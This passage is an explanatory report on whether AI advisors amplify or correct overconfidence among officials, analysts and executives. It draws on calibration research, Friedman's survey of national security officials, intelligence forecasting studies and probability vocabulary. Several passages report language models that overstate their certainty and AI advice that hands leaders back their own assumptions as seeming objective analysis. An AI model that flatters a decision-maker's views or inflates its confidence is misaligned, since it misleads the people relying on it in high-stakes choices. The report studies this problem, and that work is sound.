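# Whether AI advisors increase or reduce overconfidence in high-stakes institutional decisions

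## Overconfidence, calibration, and the two arguments about AI advice

Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy justifies. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1970s, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles among the things researchers have used it to explain. Officials, intelligence analysts and executives now often consult an AI advisor, meaning an AI system that gives a forecast, assessment or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Such a system can also overstate its certainty. This report examines whether its advice makes the person who reads it more or less overconfident.

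Suppose an official must decide whether to pull troops back from a border. She is 90% sure that a ceasefire will hold through the winter. She asks an AI advisor, which says the ceasefire will very probably hold and gives its reasons in fluent prose. She can now order the withdrawal, wait, or send the question to her analysts. Her choice depends on how sure she should be, and the AI's answer may have changed her sense of certainty.

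Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told local media that he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on running the country (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). In October 2026, the ranking members of two US House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI safeguards and record-keeping (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and someone had used AI to produce it, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). These cases show that governments already use AI in high-stakes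 work, but nobody measured the confidence of the people involved, so they don't show whether AI increased or reduced overconfidence.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that 70% of the events she calls 70% likely occur. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the two can be distinguished only over many 70% judgments. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%.

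Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. She lacks resolution, which is how well a judge's probabilities separate what turns out true from what turns out false.

Resolution, or how well an advisor's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, matters a good deal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people each got advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in resolution, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. With an AUC of 0.5, where confidence is pure noise, people ended up 67% correct. At 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, they reached 69%, 73% and 78%. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but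 had an AUC of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%. Each group had just 21 to 23 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the overall trend was strong.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

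Suppose a judge picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 60% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure. When she is right her error is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. When she is wrong it is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. Her average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. More generally, a judge who is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always states confidence $c$ scores

$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2.$$

This judge's knowledge fixes the left-hand term at 0.24. The squared term is the penalty for the gap between her confidence and her accuracy.

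| She always says | Penalty for misstated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Reporting her confidence accurately improves her score by 0.01 over answering 50%, while claiming 90% makes it 0.09 worse than accurate reporting would. Any claim above 70% scores worse than answering 50%. At 90% she does about as well as someone writing down probabilities at random, whose expected score Friedman gives as 0.335. Overconfidence can cancel real knowledge in this way, and Friedman's survey of national security officials found that it "essentially canceled out" theirs.

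### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Researchers have used the one word for three different errors, which Moore and Healy pull apart with the example of a ten-question quiz:

- **Overestimation** is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes he got five answers right and got three.
- **Overplacement** is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. A student guesses that hers was the top score when half the class beat her.
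- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results but rank themselves below others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their results but rank themselves above others. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how everyone else did, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. For example, a student might expect to score five on a quiz so hard that everybody gets two. Her sense of how it went might lower her estimate of her own score to three, but she knows less about how the others did, so she guesses that they scored four. She has overestimated her own score and ranked herself below her classmates by reasoning sensibly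 from poor evidence, without any vanity.

Overprecision is the more persistent fault. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time. Asking the question differently changes how much too narrow the ranges are, but Moore and Healy found no version that made them too wide.

Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for institutional decisions. The official at the border acts on how firmly she believes the ceasefire will hold, not on an estimate of her test score or a comparison with other officials. When someone gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, overestimation and overprecision are equivalent, because being too sure that the ceasefire will hold also means being too sure that one's answer is right. Studies that ask people how many of twenty questions they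 got right measure overestimation, and their results apply less directly to her case.

### What it means to amplify or correct

An AI advisor increases overconfidence if it widens the gap between a person's stated confidence and the person's own accuracy, and reduces overconfidence if it narrows that gap. The gap is measured over many judgments, with and without the advice.

Accuracy and overconfidence can rise together. Suppose that officials working alone are 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time, while with an AI advisor they are 92% sure and right 72% of the time. Their accuracy has risen by 7 points, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy has grown from 15 points to 20. If each official always states the average confidence, the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, because the gain in accuracy slightly outweighs the added overconfidence. A better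 Brier score therefore doesn't prove that an advisor has reduced overconfidence.

AI advice can make people right more often and still lead to worse decisions if it leaves them overconfident. Suppose an operation is worth ordering only if it is at least 90% likely to succeed. Without AI advice, an official is 80% sure of success and holds back. With it, she is 92% sure and gives the order, which fails 28% of the time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which people invest more when they think success is more likely. AI advice helps when the payoff depends only on giving the right answer, but when people also commit resources in proportion to their confidence, over-investment can cancel out the entire gain from added accuracy.

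Experiments have found several combinations of changes in accuracy and overconfidence. Using language models from 2024, Sun and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions, state their confidence, look at a model's answer and then revise. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Overconfidence, initially about 4 points, also rose, by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence.

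AI can also leave overconfidence unchanged. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people twenty logic problems from the US law school admission test. In their second study, people with ChatGPT got 13.3 right on average and thought they had got 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by just under four. This comparison doesn't support the title of Aalto University's press release for the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because people overestimated by as much without AI. The first study did find a larger bias among AI users, but its unaided group came from someone else's earlier experiment. The second study is the better guide because it recruited its own unaided group and paid participants for accurate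 self-assessment.

In principle, an advisor could raise confidence and still narrow the gap, if it raised accuracy by more. Someone who goes from 70% sure and 40% right to 85% sure and 75% right has become more confident, but her gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, which would count as correction as defined here. This requires a large gain in accuracy, and gains of that size do occur where the AI knows far more than its user. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices working on difficult biology problems were about four times as accurate with language models as with only the internet.

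*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a study in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either discussed their forecasts with peers or consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while the peer groups became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Every forecast was about the same company, though, so the optimists might have done better if Nvidia's share price had risen more.

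### The argument that AI advice amplifies overconfidence

The argument for amplification has four premises:

1. Decision-makers are overconfident to begin with.
2. The AI overstates its certainty.
3. People take on the certainty that the AI states.
4. No procedure in the institution catches the result.

Suppose the official is right 60% of the time when she says 90% on questions like whether the ceasefire will hold, and the AI's estimate for this one is 97%. If she moves a third of the way from 90% toward that figure, she ends up at about 92%. If the advice hasn't made her more accurate, the gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 30 points to 32. A more doubtful colleague who started at 70% would rise 9 points, to 79%, so on this arithmetic an overconfident advisor does the most damage to people who had doubts.

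Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, makes the general case that when a person and an AI system are both badly calibrated, their errors compound instead of cancelling. Koch infers this from other people's studies and offers no experiment of his own. But in one study Koch reviews, with 249 participants, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overrate their own competence tend to ignore AI advice they should have taken. If that holds for officials, then the more overconfident they are, the less of the AI's certainty they will absorb. The premise that decision-makers are overconfident would then count against the premise that they take on the AI's certainty.

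AI can also increase overconfidence by agreeing with whatever its user already thinks. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), an opinion essay, warns of AI amplifying leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." This can happen even if the AI isn't overconfident in its own forecasts, because the official only has to mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

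### The argument that AI advice corrects overconfidence

The argument for correction has three premises:

1. An institution can measure an AI's record and adjust its probabilities to fit.
2. People move part of the way toward the AI's advice.
3. Procedures can do the rest.

The premise about measurement rests on the fact that an institution can score an AI system's answers to a thousand questions, whereas few ministers would agree to answer that many. If events the system called 90% likely happened about 75% of the time, the institution can display 75% the next time the system produces a 90%. Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities by a rule fitted to its past record is called recalibration.

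If such ceasefires hold 60% of the time, the official's estimate of 90% is 30 points too high. If an AI advisor estimates 66% and she moves a third of the way toward that figure, her estimate falls to 82% and the gap shrinks to 22 points, even if she learns nothing else. The advisor only has to be less overconfident than she is. An estimate of 75% would also be too high, but it would still bring her down to 85%. A procedure would have to address the remaining gap. For example, a rule could require her to record her own estimate and reasons before she sees the AI's estimate, so that a colleague can challenge them.

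But a well-calibrated AI doesn't guarantee well-calibrated users. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of which were very high or very low. A third saw only its verdicts. Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error (a component of the Brier score, where 0 is perfect) falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Because participants took the test without the AI, officials who still have its advice in front of them may respond differently. Even so, an institution that recalibrates its AI can't assume that the new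 probabilities will improve its staff's calibration.

Both arguments assume that decision-makers start out overconfident and that they shift their judgments toward the AI's advice. They disagree about how certain the AI's answer is when people see it, and about whether anything in the institution affects people's confidence afterwards. Friedman thinks the effect of institutional procedures is an open question even for people working without AI, because routines might amplify officials' intuitive overconfidence, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The following sections test these premises against the evidence, beginning with how overconfident officials and analysts are without AI.

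## How well calibrated officials and intelligence analysts are

The largest body of evidence that decision-makers are overconfident comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, published in September 2025. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Studies of written intelligence reports have reached different results, and one found that analysts were underconfident.

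### Friedman's survey of officials

Friedman ran the survey in nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. In Canada, Europe and the United States, officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a degree at such a college. Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies also send civilians, who made up 27% of the participants. The colleges included the survey in their core courses, and in return each participant got feedback on their own biases. In most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part, whereas surveys of senior people often rely on a few volunteers.

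Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Most participants answered in percentages, but a random subset in four survey waves answered in words.

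Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and civilians did no better than soldiers. Officials were even more overconfident when making forecasts than when judging facts, although Friedman had no way to make the two sets of questions equally difficult.

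The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Sixteen percent did worse than they could have expected from answering at random. Participants did have some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every judgment. The more certain participants in each cohort also tended to have worse scores, which is partly a result of how Brier scores are calculated and doesn't show that they knew less.

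Friedman compared the officials with two other groups. One was 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts. The other was the Good Judgment Project, a research group whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The table gives the share of statements or predictions that turned out to be true.

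| Stated probability | Officials | Mechanical Turk | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online workers and far more overconfident than the tournament's volunteers. Executives may be similarly overconfident. In Dartmouth's account of the work, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman says that similar surveys of undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals found similar biases.

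The size of the gap depends on the questions, because people overrate themselves more on hard ones (the hard–easy effect). Some questions may be hard because they fall outside an official's specialty, as when someone who has spent her career on the Baltic is asked about Venezuelan refugees. Friedman found overconfidence in virtually every subset of the questions, so that finding looks solid, but the 33-point gap at 90% may not carry over to the subjects each official knows best.

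Participants also put less effort into a survey than they would into a real decision. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, which he says matters in office for two reasons. Initial impressions anchor later analysis, and officials often have too little time for analysis. Even when they had time, senior members of the George W. Bush administration put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that the US military could easily stabilize the country.

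### The bias toward false positives

The officials were too certain, and they were also too ready to believe that false statements were true. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with an error of 33 points for statements they rated 90% likely. If they had only been too certain, the two errors should have been equal, because a 10% rating expresses as much certainty as a 90% rating.

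This could have been an accident of wording. If a survey contains more false statements than true ones, even people with no bias either way will seem to believe too much. To test this, Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each participant one of them at random. Half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Whichever group had killed more, the two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

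Friedman suggests two possible causes. People may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with whatever proposition they are given. Either way, how a question is framed affects the answer. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that organizing the work around the single hypothesis that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this bias worse, and recommends dividing the probability among several explanations instead.

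The official at the border could make the same mistake. She might say 60% when asked how likely the ceasefire is to hold, and 50% when asked how likely it is to collapse. The two answers should total 100%, but she won't notice the inconsistency if she only ever considers the first question.

Both biases persisted when participants used words instead of numbers. Friedman had some participants choose from the standard terms that US intelligence uses for probability, which gave him 13,480 verbal judgments. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The two terms express the same degree of certainty, but the officials were wrong almost three times as often when they used "almost certain".

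### What brief training changes

Before taking the survey, 689 randomly chosen participants read a short text with a graph of earlier cohorts' overconfidence. The text explained that almost all participants in those cohorts would have scored better if they had been less certain, and it took two minutes to read on average. Another 643 participants took the survey without reading it. Those who read the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest.

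Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. On average, the untrained participants put 78% on the answer they favored, and the trained ones put 73%. The trained group still did worse than it would have by answering 50% throughout. The text lowered participants' confidence in general without teaching them which of their judgments to doubt, so it helps only people who are already too confident.

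In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. In the other, they judged whether statements such as "New York-Newark, USA had a larger population than Tokyo, Japan in 2020" were true, and said how sure they were. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges but underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course made them less confident on both tasks, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the statements. How much an analyst improved on one task was unrelated to how much they improved on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts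 less confident without making them better at telling when they were right.

### Forecasters who keep score

The Good Judgment Project is the best evidence that people can be well calibrated about world politics. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. The forecasts covered 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

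They did worst when they were most certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The table above gives a lower figure, 85%, which Friedman took from an earlier paper on the project. Forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, and many of these misses came from people who had committed themselves long before the question closed.

The volunteers were highly educated (26% had doctorates), and they worked under conditions that few officials have. They learned their Brier scores as questions closed, and a leaderboard ranked them. They could skip questions and revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The website also made them divide 100% among the possible outcomes, which guards against the false-positive bias, since nobody can give 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. Because every volunteer worked under these conditions, the project's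 results can't show how much each condition contributed to the good calibration.

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to take an hour of online training in probability, which included a warning about overconfidence, and some to work in online teams of about fifteen.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
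| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by lowering forecasters' confidence, while working in teams helped mainly by making them more accurate. The effect of the single hour of training lasted through the following year. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had little relation to their accuracy or calibration, so how well someone thinks she knows a subject is a poor guide to whether she needs correcting.

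### What happens in written intelligence reports

Officials read reports that analysts have written, argued over and revised. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Between 2005 and 2011, these analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

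The forecasts were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers out of the main analysis because their outcomes were ambiguous, which might have made the results look better than they should. When they included those forecasts with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

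The analysts' confidence fell short of their accuracy by about 8 points on average. The median shortfall was about 11 points on harder forecasts and 4 on easier ones, the reverse of the usual hard–easy effect. The shortfall was also larger on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers.

Since the analysts erred in a consistent direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct them by formula. If $f$ is the analyst's probability, the adjusted probability $t$ is

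$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}.$$

When $a$ is greater than 1, the formula pushes every probability away from 50%. The best value for these analysts was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. Mandel and Barnes then rounded the results to the scale the analysts already used, so 60% became 75%, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This reduced the average gap between the forecasts and perfect calibration from 12.7 points to 4.6. They fitted the rule to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

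Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the rule. Friedman's officials, for example, were right on 57% of the judgments they made with 90% confidence. Applying the rule would turn each of those judgments into a certainty and worsen their Brier score from 0.35 to 0.43.

American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons have a more uneven record. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 US intelligence assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The raw figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* show that accuracy rose sharply between 1957–58 and 1960–66. Of the judgments stated as certain, 6 of 14 were right in the early period and 29 of 31 in the later one. Of those at 75%, 6 of 17 were right in the early period and 25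 of 33 in the later one. The Brier score calculated from the full set of figures is about 0.38 for 1957–58, much worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.12 for 1960–66.

Most of the early errors were false positives. The 1957 and 1958 estimates repeatedly and wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to countries such as Canada, Belgium and Sweden. Of the 43 testable assessments from those two years, 32 predicted that a country would seek nuclear weapons, and fewer than half of these were right. The assessments came from only a few estimates, though, so many of the errors may reflect a single mistaken belief that nuclear weapons were about to spread widely.

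Miller argues that accuracy improved because the analysts learned from these failures, and considers several other explanations. President Kennedy gave the issue more priority, but accuracy had already risen before he took office. The first spy satellites mostly watched countries other than those for which the estimates had improved, and a photograph of a reactor reveals little about a government's intentions. The analysts might also have protected themselves by writing more vaguely, but vague assessments were slightly more common in the 1950s. This evidence makes the main alternatives less likely, but it doesn't prove that learning was the cause.

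Reports from the 2010s were less well calibrated. Friedman cites a study in which Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts and found them overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated on the whole. The reports stated their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. These readers' estimates leaned toward their own opinions, so some of the poor calibration may come from the readers rather than the reports.

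### Why the findings differ

Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions from memory in one sitting, while the Canadian analysts consulted colleagues on their forecasts and then sent them to a manager, who had the final say. Mandel and Barnes think accountability made the analysts cautious, because they had to defend their work to managers and skeptical readers, and being wrong about something important would have hurt them most. Friedman likewise suggests that the Canadian office may have overcorrected for its analysts' intuitive overconfidence.

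Review can't be the whole explanation. A board of senior officials supervised the American nuclear estimates of the 1950s, which were badly overconfident. The reports that Stastny and Lehner scored also reflected the consensus of analysts from several agencies. And the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's experiment were underconfident on a city-population quiz that no manager would see.

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the difference. An analyst writing a report can largely stick to forecasts she has good grounds for, such as a Canadian one that it was "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Someone taking a survey has to answer whatever is asked, and the tournament's organizers also excluded questions whose answers seemed more than 90% certain either way. People who are right 94% of the time can be overconfident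 by at most six percentage points on average, but they can be underconfident by much more. Mandel and Barnes argue that easy questions don't explain their result, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones. But even on those, the analysts distinguished very well between what would and wouldn't happen, so the questions may have been hard only compared with the rest.

Analysts are accountable for their forecasts, while the officials who read them are accountable for decisions and may never have to state a probability for the beliefs behind those decisions. None of these studies tracked a judgment from analyst to official, but together they suggest that overconfident officials could easily be reading overly cautious reports.

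### How the same AI advice could help one person and harm another

Suppose a policymaker is 90% sure on questions where she is right 57% of the time, like the officials in Friedman's survey. Suppose also that an analyst is 75% sure on questions where he is right 90% of the time, hedging as the Canadian analysts did. Each consults an AI advisor and shifts their confidence a third of the way toward its estimate, but neither becomes more accurate.

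| | Right | Sure before | Sure after the AI says 60% | Sure after the AI says 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 57% | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| Analyst | 90% | 75% | 70% | 82% |

The cautious advice cuts the policymaker's overconfidence from 33 points to 23, but increases the analyst's underconfidence from 15 points to 20. The very confident advice improves the analyst's calibration and makes the policymaker's slightly worse. In practice, a good advisor would also know something about the case, which could help them both, but a general push toward caution or certainty helps only someone who errs in the other direction.

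An AI advisor that hedges would therefore help many of the officials Friedman surveyed but make forecasts worse in an office like the Canadian one, where they were already too timid. The harm could be hard to notice because a forecast of 70% instead of 75% looks prudent, but it would give a minister less reason to act on something the analysts had good grounds to expect. Mandel and Barnes also note that readers who know a source is timid may already be adjusting for it, so if someone corrects the forecasts without telling them, those readers will correct them a second time.

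An institution would have to score its own past judgments to know which kind of advice it needs. Most intelligence organizations don't do this, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), so they don't know what biases their analysts have. Participants in every cohort Friedman surveyed said this kind of feedback was new to them. Part of the obstacle is that analysts seldom write their probabilities as numbers, and a Brier score can't be calculated from words like "could" or "might".

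## Words and numbers for stating probability

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies finished a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

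Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked through the text and agreed on its wording without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

Readers can therefore take a judgment to be more or less certain than the writer meant. If an analyst uses a word to mean 65% and an official takes it to mean 85%, the official ends up overconfident even if the analyst was well calibrated. The same misreading can happen when an AI advisor states probabilities in words.

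### Kent's chart and the scale in ICD 203

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem by assigning odds to words. Their first chart had eleven terms, which drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The next had five: "almost certain" (93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility".

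Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but a lot of disagreement about other terms.

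US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of such words of estimative probability, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Analysts who put a likelihood into words must use the scale's terms. The last column below gives the median probability people assigned to the same or similar words in a 2015 survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider, which *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces.

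| Term in ICD 203 | Official range | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 2% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 5% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 20% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% ("about even") |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 70% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 90% ("highly likely") |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 95% |

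People read "likely" and "very likely" roughly as the scale intends, but they take "unlikely" to mean 20%, the bottom of its official range. An analyst who thinks a coup has a 40% chance can correctly call it "unlikely", and a typical reader will be far too sure that it won't happen. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance "unlikely" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended.

One remedy is to base the official ranges on how people interpret the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Readers understood these better than the scales that the US National Intelligence Council, British defence intelligence and the UN's climate panel were using.

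A simpler remedy is to print the number. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations matched an official scale better when they saw a number, with or without a word, than when they saw only a word.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the reverse. For example, telling the official at the border that the ceasefire is "unlikely to collapse" sounds like advice to withdraw the troops, whereas telling her that it has a 35% chance of collapsing leaves the choice to her.

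### Why "likely, with low confidence" confuses readers

ICD 203 also lets analysts rate their analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis for a judgment is. The rating can reflect the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's grasp of the topic. It is separate from the likelihood of the event, and the directive forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

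Suppose two analysts each tell the official that the ceasefire will likely hold, and both mean 65%. One has studied dozens of similar ceasefires, about 65% of which held, and reports high confidence. The other relies on a single informant in the rebel camp and reports low confidence. If the official has to decide today, she should treat the ceasefire as 65% likely to hold in either case. If she can delay the decision, the second analyst's low confidence is a reason to wait, because checking the informant's story might move the estimate to 30% or 90%.

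But a reader can easily take "likely, with low confidence" to mean a weaker kind of "likely", perhaps 50%. This reader counts the weak evidence twice, since the analyst already allowed for it by saying 65% instead of something higher.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes three meanings of "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much new information could change it. An analyst can be confident in one sense but not another. For example, she might trust all her sources and still expect next week's talks to change her estimate completely. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell which sense the analyst meant.

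Confidence and likelihood are different, but they aren't independent. A National Intelligence University paper, written in about 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this judgment. But it wouldn't make sense for her to call the invasion almost certain and say she has low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

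According to the paper, intelligence agencies used explicit confidence levels only occasionally before the controversy over the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. That estimate included confidence levels but didn't explain them. Agencies later disagreed about what the levels should measure, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers complained, so in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence told the staff who prepared the president's daily brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence extended the rule in 2015, but the confusion continued.

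In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) tested several ways of explaining the ratings. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. The first two experiments had 275 and 796 participants. A glossary of probability terms, or a numerical range in the text, helped participants interpret the likelihoods but not the confidence levels. Even a glossary with ranges that varied with the confidence level didn't help.

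In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke told participants why the analyst was uncertain, and their approval of the operation then corresponded better to the confidence level. This suggests that analysts should give the reason for their uncertainty, such as "this rests on one informant we haven't been able to check", and not just write "low confidence". An AI advisor could do the same.

### What numbers do to readers and to writers

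Many intelligence professionals object that numerical probabilities imply more rigor than the evidence supports. If they are right, officials who see percentages should be more willing to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials and 1,458 online workers.

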